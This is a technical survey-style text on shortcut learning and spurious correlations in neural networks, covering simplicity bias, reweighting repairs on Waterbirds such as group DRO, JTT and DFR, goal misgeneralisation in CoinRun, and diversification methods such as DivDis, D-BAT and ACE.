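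where p is the model's prediction, +1 or −1. Using only the shortcut gives a reliance of 1, and using only the core feature gives −1. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus the ideal classifier's. Suppose a model agrees with the shortcut on 90% of the grid and with the core feature on 60%. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so its reliance is 0.6. If the ideal classifier has a reliance of −0.2, the bias is 0.8.

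When both features were 90% predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on whichever was more available. When a less predictive shortcut was amplified enough, the network relied on it more than on the core feature. This bias increased with depth. Linear networks showed little of it, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The units could be ReLU, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, or tanh, which are smoother.

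The two-feature model above is also linear, but it favours the stronger feature because colour and shape always agreed in its training data. Many weightings therefore fitted equally well, and the features' strengths determined which one training reached. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features that often disagree, and trained with squared error. Under those conditions a linear model has a single best weighting, and amplifying a feature only reduces the weight it needs.

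They also analysed very wide two-layer networks mathematically. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features however available they are. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the first feature when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its bell curve's centre from zero. Predictivities of 90% and 70% correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 0.52, so the weaker feature wins if its amplification is more than about 2.4 times as large. The proof uses a quadratic approximation of the network's behaviour and assumes that the features vary little around their centres. The difference in sensitivity also shows up only in a ninth derivative. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

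In images, a feature's availability can depend on how much area it covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the images. When the circle was large enough, the network relied on it too much, even though the square was more predictive. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, the network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour reduced this excess reliance. Area may also explain why networks rely on texture and background more generally, since both usually cover much of an image.

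### Rules and exemplars

Two networks that prefer the same feature can still differ in how they combine features. A rule-based learner uses as few features as the examples require, while an exemplar-based learner judges a new input by its overall similarity to the training examples. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) uses a method from cognitive psychology to separate this difference from a preference for particular features.

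Their protocol trains the same kind of model on three datasets and tests it on a combination that none of them contains. In terms of the coloured shapes, the concept is "square" and the test input is a blue square:

| Condition | Positives | Negatives | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Red squares | Blue circles | Could be either | Could be either |
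| Zero shot | Red squares | Red circles | Positive | Positive |
| Partial exposure | Red squares | Red and blue circles | Positive | Could be either |

Cue conflict measures feature bias, which is the accuracy on blue squares minus 0.5. A positive value means that the model prefers shape and a negative one that it prefers colour. Exemplar bias is the accuracy after zero-shot training minus the accuracy after partial exposure. The additional blue circles do not contradict the rule "square", so a rule-based learner should ignore their colour. An exemplar-based learner now finds that a blue square resembles the positives in shape and some of the negatives in colour. ("Red and square" also fits the partial-exposure data, so the rule-based answer depends on a preference for fewer features.)

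Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on simple two-dimensional data. A linear classifier had no exemplar bias, a Gaussian process (a method that predicts from similarity to the training points) had a lot, and small neural networks were in between.

They then trained a recurrent network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the presence of the word "film" as the spurious feature. Its accuracy on the unseen combination was 19.7% after cue conflict, so it relied much more on the word than on the sentiment. Its accuracy was 84% after zero-shot training but only 30.1% after partial exposure. The network could learn sentiment, but it also used the word whenever it helped to separate the examples.

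On photographs of celebrities, feature bias varied widely between pairs of attributes, such as "male" and "high cheekbones". Exemplar bias remained even for pairs that were equally easy for the networks, and it did not depend on the networks' width or depth. Removing correctly labelled data could therefore improve accuracy. When networks were trained to recognise men and tested on images of blond men, accuracy was 60% if the training data included blond women and 75% if it did not.

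Dasgupta and colleagues argue that this is not just sensitivity to correlation, because accuracy barely dropped in another dataset with the same correlation between the two features. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, by their formulas, a quarter of the positives in the other dataset had exactly the combination used in the test.

### A proof for XOR

Unlike the two-feature model, whose inputs are fixed, a neural network must also learn to construct its features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random batch of examples, can still favour the spurious feature.

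Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is positive when the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers with the logistic loss, using fresh examples at every step. The main theorem also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must shrink toward zero as d grows.

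Training then goes through three phases:

1. Very briefly, the hidden units' weights on the third number change sign where necessary, so that every unit pushes the output in the direction of the spurious feature.
2. The spurious weights grow exponentially. The core weights can grow at a similar rate, but they begin with a push that is smaller by a factor of about √d, apart from logarithms. By the end of this phase, the network's output almost always follows the third number.
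3. For most of the remaining training, the margins on typical examples are large, so the gradient is small. The spurious weights grow more slowly, and the growth of the core weights shrinks exponentially with the margin.

As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on typical examples and to 0% on exceptions. The network is trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the third number were uninformative, so the spurious feature prevents it from learning XOR in that time. The theorem doesn't cover longer training.

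It also leaves open what happens when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. In simulations with 100 inputs, networks did learn XOR if exceptions were common enough. Some hidden units then specialised in the core feature and others kept the spurious one, which matters for methods that reweight examples or retrain the last layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single unit, in which the core feature grows exponentially at the rate

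R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

once the spurious weight has settled. The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%, so the core feature takes much longer to catch up as exceptions become rarer. The full proof covers only two-layer networks, inputs of +1 and −1, and one feature of each kind.

### Whether the bias is unavoidable

Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found that the feature a network favours depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. They let this function take almost any shape by adjusting about 50 points on its curve. They repeatedly trained a network with a fixed curve, then changed the curve to improve the network's accuracy on validation data.

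They tested this on collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. In training, both the digit and the photograph indicated the label. A ReLU network relied only on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. An activation function optimised for the photographs shifted the same architecture's reliance towards them, and another function shifted it towards the digits.

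This is good evidence that gradient descent is not the only cause, but optimising the function does not solve the problem. To optimise it, Teney and colleagues used validation images in which only one of the tiles predicted the label, so they already had examples that separated the two rules. The network was also less accurate on the photographs than one trained on photographs alone, and with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. On ordinary image classification, the learned functions were barely better than ReLU. The result is compatible with a milder version of Hermann and colleagues' claim, in which nonlinear networks always favour available features but the architecture helps determine which features are available.

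The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which rule a network learns. Dragutinović and colleagues compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update so that strong and weak features develop at about the same speed. The researchers added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that indicated the label. When they later made the pixel and the digit disagree, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. SGD learns the strongest feature first, which is an advantage when that feature is the core one, as the digit was here. But when they made the pixel brighter in training, Muon did better than SGD at recognising digits without the pixel.

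## Spurious features with exceptions in the training data

Even a few training examples that break a spurious correlation are evidence for the intended rule. Ordinary training makes poor use of them because the model can remove most of the loss by learning an easy feature before these exceptions have much effect. Most fixes give the exceptions more influence, and differ mainly in how the developer finds the exceptions.

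### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the work on these repairs uses a dataset called Waterbirds. To build it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, oceans and lakes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training set 95% of each kind have the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four groups:

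| Group | Training images | Share | A classifier that sees only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | all right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | all wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | all right |

The background classifier gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right (95.0%), but it gets all 240 exceptions wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

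There are also 1,199 validation images, which developers use to choose settings such as the length of training, and 5,794 test images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In both sets, half of each kind of bird are on land and half on water, so the rare groups are large enough to measure. The background classifier would get only 50% of the test images right, but its published average would still be 95%, because by convention these averages weight each group by its share of the training set.

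Ordinary training does better than the background classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Later papers got 73% to 75% in the worst group from ordinary training by choosing the settings more carefully, so tuning may explain some of a repair's apparent gain over 60%.

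### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and the 56 waterbirds on land contribute little to that average. Sagawa and colleagues' repair, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks instead for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on the training images in group g. Reducing the loss on landbirds on land achieves nothing as long as waterbirds on land have a higher loss.

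The procedure gives each group a weight, all equal at first, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, and a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

If two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.1 and η is 1, the second group has about 2.7 times the weight of the first after each group's weight is updated once.

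With standard settings, this wasn't enough. The network fitted every training image, so the loss was close to zero in all four groups and there was almost nothing left to reduce. Worst-group test accuracy rose only to 76.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the network sorts celebrity photographs by hair colour and blond men are the rare group, it was 41.1% with either method.

Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the network from fitting the training set perfectly by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual. Ordinary training then fit the exceptions poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%. Group DRO reached 84.6%, but its accuracy on the smallest group was still 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. They therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is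 a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%.

Sampling each group equally often reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, so most of the improvement there comes from balancing the groups. In another dataset, MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Equal sampling did worse than ordinary training on this dataset, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% compared with 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

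Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must identify the spurious feature and annotate it. Rough labels can be good enough. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

The method assumes little about the order in which a network learns its features, but it does assume that the exceptions are too varied for the network to fit without the core feature. A network can satisfy the objective by memorising 56 images without learning anything about birds, so the penalty on large weights is very important.

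### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

Group labels are expensive, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced most of them with a network's own errors. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time, and list the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network on the same data, with each listed example repeated many times.

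The training examples need no group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training in the same study.

The published percentages imply a list of about 257 images. It included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 70 of the 184 landbirds on water. But more than half of the list, about 135 images, were waterbirds on water, which aren't exceptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network got these wrong because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between the two classes. When the researchers replaced every image on the list with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed (86.0%), so it depends on how many images from each group are on the list, not on which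 ones.

JTT still needs group labels on the validation set, to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%, below that of well-tuned ordinary training. The labelled set can be small, though. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with 119 validation images and 76.0% with half as many.

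LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the method works only if the first network learns the spurious feature before the core one. Their proof for XOR describes a case where this happens. The handwritten digits with a bright pixel are a counterexample, since SGD favoured the digit and a first network's mistakes would therefore provide little information about the pixel. MultiNLI also fits the assumption poorly. The worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the mistakes, and JTT reached 72.6% accuracy on that group, about five points below group DRO. If the first network trains for too long, it also fits the exceptions, so they drop off the list of mistakes. Wrongly labelled examples tend to appear on the list, and repeating them does harm.

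### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, checked this by testing networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on standard Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey did slightly better on the grey images, at 95.5%. The first network's embedding evidently contained the information needed to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

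Their repair, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only that layer:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the embeddings of a smaller set of images in which all groups are equally common.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to these embeddings, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the validation set, so DFR needs no group labels on the training data. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%. (They list the same four group sizes for Waterbirds but match them to the wrong groups.) They also compiled results for the other methods:

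| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| JTT | validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| DFR | validation, for training and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The comparison that gives DFR a small lead on Waterbirds is slightly unfair, because DFR trains its last layer on validation images that the other methods use only for tuning. Those images include more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set does. Kirichenko and colleagues reply, reasonably, that anyone who has such images should train on them. Their method also needs much less compute, since fitting the new layer takes minutes.

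These results date from 2019 to 2022, but newer methods still build on them. For example, *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) uses several learned prototypes for each class in Waterbirds to try to capture different subgroups without group labels. One prototype matched gulls standing upright on varied backgrounds, but another matched compact diving birds, many of them in front of bamboo, so subgroups found this way can still reflect both the bird and the background.

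DFR relies on ordinary training having already put the core feature into the embedding. This is probably true on Waterbirds, because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many species of bird. It is not true in the setting of LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, where the core feature is suppressed and a new last layer has little of it to use. In their simulations with more exceptions, the core and spurious features have separate units, which would suit DFR because the new layer can give the spurious units no weight.

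Even when the core feature is present, the new layer may not isolate it. When Kirichenko and colleagues used texture-scrambled images to apply DFR to an ImageNet network that classified by texture, the share of its decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions, where the spurious feature was a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group, rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped sharply, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

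### Large learning rates

The learning rate is the size of each gradient step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) that raising it can give some of the benefit of reweighting without a list of exceptions. They trained several kinds of network on artificial datasets in which 2.5% or 10% of the examples were exceptions. In general, the larger the learning rate, the better the networks did on test data without the spurious correlation, up to the point where training became unstable. Larger learning rates also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds.

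In their explanation, the network follows the spurious feature early in training. Large steps quickly increase its weights and its confidence, so it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. Suppose that 5% of the examples are exceptions, and that the margin is 1 on typical examples and −1 on exceptions. The logistic losses are then 0.31 and 1.31, and the exceptions account for 18% of the total loss. If the margins grow to 4 and −4, the losses are 0.018 and 4.018, and the exceptions account for 92%. The next steps therefore mostly reduce the network's reliance on the spurious feature. With small steps this effect is weaker, and the network can keep the spurious feature while it memorises the exceptions.

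In line with this, networks did better on the unbiased test data when exceptions had at some point made up a larger share of the loss. This is a correlation, and Barsbey and colleagues say they are far from a complete explanation. The method needs no group labels in training, but a developer still needs test examples that break the spurious correlation to confirm that a particular learning rate has helped. The mechanism also requires that the network learn the spurious feature first and that the training data contain exceptions for it to get wrong. In their experiments, the core feature was always reliable. If many labels were wrong, large steps would presumably give the mislabelled examples more influence too.

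### Editing examples until the label flips

Developers can also create exceptions. To produce counterfactually augmented data, a person or a language model makes the smallest edit to an example that changes its correct label, and the developer trains on both versions. This is similar to Winston's near misses. For example, changing "a dull thriller" to "a gripping thriller" turns a negative review into a positive one. "Thriller" now appears with both labels, so it doesn't help predict either.

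Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few edits as possible. A recurrent network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the edited ones. When they added edited reviews to the training data, it classified 81.5% of the original test reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. Much of the gain was on the edited test reviews, which were produced by the same kind of worker under the same instructions as the edited training reviews, so it could partly reflect familiarity with how those workers edit.

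Tests on other data were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared models trained on edits of SNLI, a dataset like MultiNLI, with models trained on unedited sets of similar size. The models trained on edits generalised no better, and they did worse on some deliberately difficult examples.

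Joshi and He (2022) explained why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Editors change some core features and leave others alone, and a model can fail to learn the ones they leave alone because the procedure treats everything unedited as spurious. Suppose that the remark "I kept checking my watch" appears only in negative reviews, and that editors change only adjectives. Each such remark then occurs once in a negative original and once in its positive edit, so, like "thriller", it doesn't help predict the label in the combined data.

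Joshi and He also found that edits can strengthen existing spurious correlations. This could happen if editors habitually insert "not" to create a contradiction. Edited data need no group labels, but the edits must together cover all of the core features and follow no pattern of their own. Language models make it cheaper to produce many edits, but this helps only if the edits are varied.

### Finding and checking shortcuts automatically

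Except for edited data and large learning rates, these repairs require someone to know the spurious feature, if only to label a validation set. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this step for text classifiers. Their system works in four stages:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
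2. The system runs the code on the training data and keeps the patterns that go with a label more often than chance would explain. They have to pass the same test again on a separate part of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier actually uses each pattern. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, a second language model checks that the meaning relevant to the label has survived, and the system measures how far the classifier's prediction moves.
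4. It uses the confirmed patterns to sort the training data into groups, and retrains the last layer on a balanced selection, as in DFR.

The edits in the third stage change the suspected spurious feature and preserve the label, which is the reverse of counterfactually augmented data. They are needed because a correlation in the data doesn't show that a model relies on it. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a given model's predictions may not depend on the word.

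Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on two language models, both trained on MultiNLI. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on HANS, a test set in which two sentences can share most of their words without one following from the other. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. The automatic groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% there, the same as DFR achieved in 2022 with labels written by people. For sentiment classification, the system found no pattern that the models used, and retraining on unconfirmed patterns didn't help, which suggests that the third stage is worth including.

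The system can find only shortcuts that a language model proposes and a short piece of code can detect, so it could miss a tone of voice or a style of argument. Like DFR, it assumes that the core feature is already in the embedding. A language model still has to judge which patterns are irrelevant to the task, because the data don't determine this.

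## Spurious features that hold in every training example

Reweighting gives exceptions more influence, so it can't help when there are none. Suppose a method gives each training example x_i, with label y_i, a weight w_i and looks for the rule h that minimises

Σ w_i ℓ(h(x_i), y_i),

where ℓ is the loss on one example. If every square is red and every circle is blue, the rules "red" and "square" give the same output on every x_i, so their weighted losses are equal whatever the weights are. New weights might change which rule gradient descent happens to reach, but they are not evidence for either one.

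The repairs in the previous section fail for this reason. Without waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, group DRO has no loss to reduce in those groups, JTT finds no exceptions among its first network's mistakes, and DFR has no balanced set to fit its new layer on. *Diversify and Disambiguate* tested ordinary training, group DRO and JTT on the collages of handwritten digits and vehicles from the work on simplicity bias. None of them did better than guessing (50%) on collages that mixed digits and vehicles freely.

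Training several networks separately doesn't help much either, because they tend to learn the same easy feature. On Waterbirds-CC, a version of Waterbirds without the training examples that break the correlation between bird and background, *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% for an ensemble of two networks.

When a spurious feature holds in every training example, the learner needs other information to distinguish it from the intended concept. A labelled picture of a duck on grass provides this, because the bird and the background suggest different labels. Without its label, the picture shows that the bird can appear without its usual background, but not which of the two the teacher meant. The remaining source of information is a prior preference for some rules over others, such as a preference for sparse rules or an ordinary network's bias towards features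 that are easy to learn.

### CoinRun

A well-known demonstration comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of labels, and comes to act in ways that bring more reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Training covered 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

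"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays capable in a new setting but gets little reward because it pursues an unintended goal.

"Go right" was only one of the possible wrong goals. The agent's two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward, had learned different rules from the same rewards. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest just in front of the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

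In another test of colour against shape, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original line in colour, in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the line blocked the way.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), which includes a replication, found that even limited variety could be enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

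Success rates in CoinRun need a baseline, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran their own version of the experiment and found that a policy of random rightward moves and jumps got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent got it in 59.13%, and they attribute the difference to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training in which levels that separate the two goals are very rare. If these levels make up a share α of training and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best possible score can therefore produce that agent.

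One proposal is to train the agent on the levels where its regret is highest. Regret is the best achievable reward minus the agent's own, so an agent that plays every level perfectly has zero regret. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average regret is therefore at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training.

One experiment trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on random levels, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods taught it to find the cheese when only 1% did. The most flexible one worked at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, but it needed the exact best reward for each level. When it had to estimate that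 reward in a more complex game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

Replaying levels with high regret is a kind of reweighting, so it fails when α is zero. The flexible method could still succeed if it were allowed to move the cheese out of the corner when editing levels, because this would create new exceptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is still correct in the edited levels.

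### Learning several rules at once

When the training data cannot distinguish between two rules, a network can learn both, and the choice between them can be made later. The methods below train a network with two heads, or two separate networks, and require both to fit the labelled data. They also encourage the two sets of predictions to differ on unlabelled inputs from the new setting.

The mix rate, the share of new inputs on which the two concepts disagree, determines how far apart the predictions should be. If 100 new shapes consist of 45 red squares, 45 blue circles, five red circles and five blue squares, the mix rate for "red" and "square" is 10%.

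DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, makes the two heads' predictions statistically independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. It does this by minimising their mutual information,

Σ P(a, b) ln[P(a, b) / (P₁(a)P₂(b))],

where the sum runs over the four pairs of predictions, P(a, b) is how often the first head predicts a while the second predicts b, and P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies for each head alone. If "red" and "square" each hold for half of the new shapes and the mix rate is 50%, the correct pair of rules has a mutual information of zero. At a mix rate of 10%, the correct pair scores 0.37, so the loss pushes the heads away from it. At 100% it scores 0.69, the worst possible value.

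D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues published in 2022, asks for disagreement on every new input. It first trains one network in the ordinary way and then trains a second to oppose it. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "positive", the loss on a new input is

−ln[(1 − p₁)p₂ + p₁(1 − p₂)].

When both networks are 99% sure, the loss is 0.02 if they disagree and 3.9 if they agree. Penalising agreement is right when the mix rate is 100%, because the correct pair of rules then disagrees on every input. At a mix rate of 10%, the correct pair agrees on nine inputs in ten and incurs the larger loss on each of them.

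Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, ask for confident disagreement on only a chosen share of the new inputs. ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and training repeats three steps:

1. Find the set A of the k new inputs that are most likely to be negative for the first head and positive for the second, which are those with the largest (1 − p₁)p₂.
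2. Find the set B of the k inputs with the largest p₁(1 − p₂), where the heads disagree the other way round.
3. Take a gradient step on the ordinary loss for the labelled data, plus a multiple of

(1/k) Σ_A [−ln(1 − p₁) − ln p₂] + (1/k) Σ_B [−ln p₁ − ln(1 − p₂)].

With 100 new inputs and a lower bound of 10%, k is 5. Suppose that on a blue square, the first head gives "positive" a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.7. The product for set A is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. On a red square where both heads give "positive" 0.95, the product is about 0.05. ACE therefore puts the blue square in A, where its loss is 0.87, and the next step raises the first head's probability of "negative" and the second head's probability of "positive" for that square. The red square stays out of both sets, so the heads can keep giving it the same label.

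Daniels and colleagues proved when each loss gives the correct pair of concepts the lowest possible value:

| Method | What it asks for on new inputs | Mix rate at which the correct pair has the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Statistical independence | The rate that independence implies (50% if each concept holds for half of the inputs) |
| D-BAT | Disagreement on every input | 100% |
| ACE | Confident disagreement on a chosen share | Any rate that is at least the chosen share, in each direction of disagreement |

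A loss with this property can still lead to the wrong pair of rules, because other pairs may reach the same minimum. Ordinary training, for example, has the property at any mix rate because it ignores the new inputs.

### Results across mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which the spurious feature was completely correlated with the intended one. One was a set of points on a plane, and two combined handwritten digits with pictures of clothes or vehicles. The others were versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI without exceptions to the correlation. They set the mix rate of the new inputs to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and measured how well the two heads recovered both the intended concept and the spurious one.

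Averaged over the datasets, ACE with a lower bound of 10% did best when the mix rate was 10%, and ACE with a lower bound of 50% did best at 50% and above. The 50% version did poorly when the true mix rate was below its bound. DivDis had its best results at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the theory predicts, but neither beat the better version of ACE at those rates. D-BAT also did poorly on datasets where neither concept was much easier than the other, since its first network may then learn a mixture of the two.

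A developer therefore has to guess the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several lower bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. This method needs no labels from the new setting. It gave a strong signal on the artificial image datasets and a moderate one on the photographs, but they used the true answers to choose how large a rise counts as noticeable.

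On the original Waterbirds data, which contain exceptions, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE with the 50% bound, 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. JTT reached 86.7% when tuned with group labels, so a method that looks for exceptions is probably the better choice when exceptions exist. *Diversify and Disambiguate* had reported 81.0% to 85.6% for DivDis on the same dataset, depending on the tuning, which suggests that these methods are sensitive to details of the set-up.

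In a test on language models, ACE detected faked measurements better than DivDis and two simple baselines, but not as well as a probe trained on inconsistencies between measurements. (Two of the paper's authors work for Aligned AI, a company that partly funded it, and ACE has a patent pending.)

### Dependence on the learner

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already found that DivDis and D-BAT do best at different mix rates, and that accuracy can fall by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. They also showed that looking for rules that disagree is not enough to find the intended one. For n new inputs, there can be 2n − 1 rules that all fit the training data and agree with each other on at most half of the new inputs, but do no better than guessing on them.

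In the coloured shapes example, suppose the teacher means "square" and the new inputs are a red circle and a blue square, so n is 2. The rules "red", "red and square" and "red or square" all fit the training examples of red squares and blue circles, and any two of them disagree on at least one new shape. "Red" gets both new shapes wrong, and each of the others gets one right. A method that selected rules only for their disagreement could return these three and miss "square".

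In practice, the learner's own bias has to make the intended rule one of the likely candidates. When Benoit and colleagues varied the architecture and the pretraining, the second-best choice was 10 to 20 points worse than the best, and no choice was best on both datasets. Learning more rules didn't help D-BAT with its second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, where worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two rules or five.

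The best architecture can depend on the unlabelled data. For a two-way classification of CIFAR-10 photographs, Benoit and colleagues used the same labelled data with two different sets of unlabelled photographs. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. With the other, the figures were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT trains a second network to disagree with the first on the unlabelled inputs, so the second network learns the intended rule only if that rule gives those inputs the opposite labels to the first network's. The researchers built the two sets to produce this reversal, so the results don't show how often it occurs.

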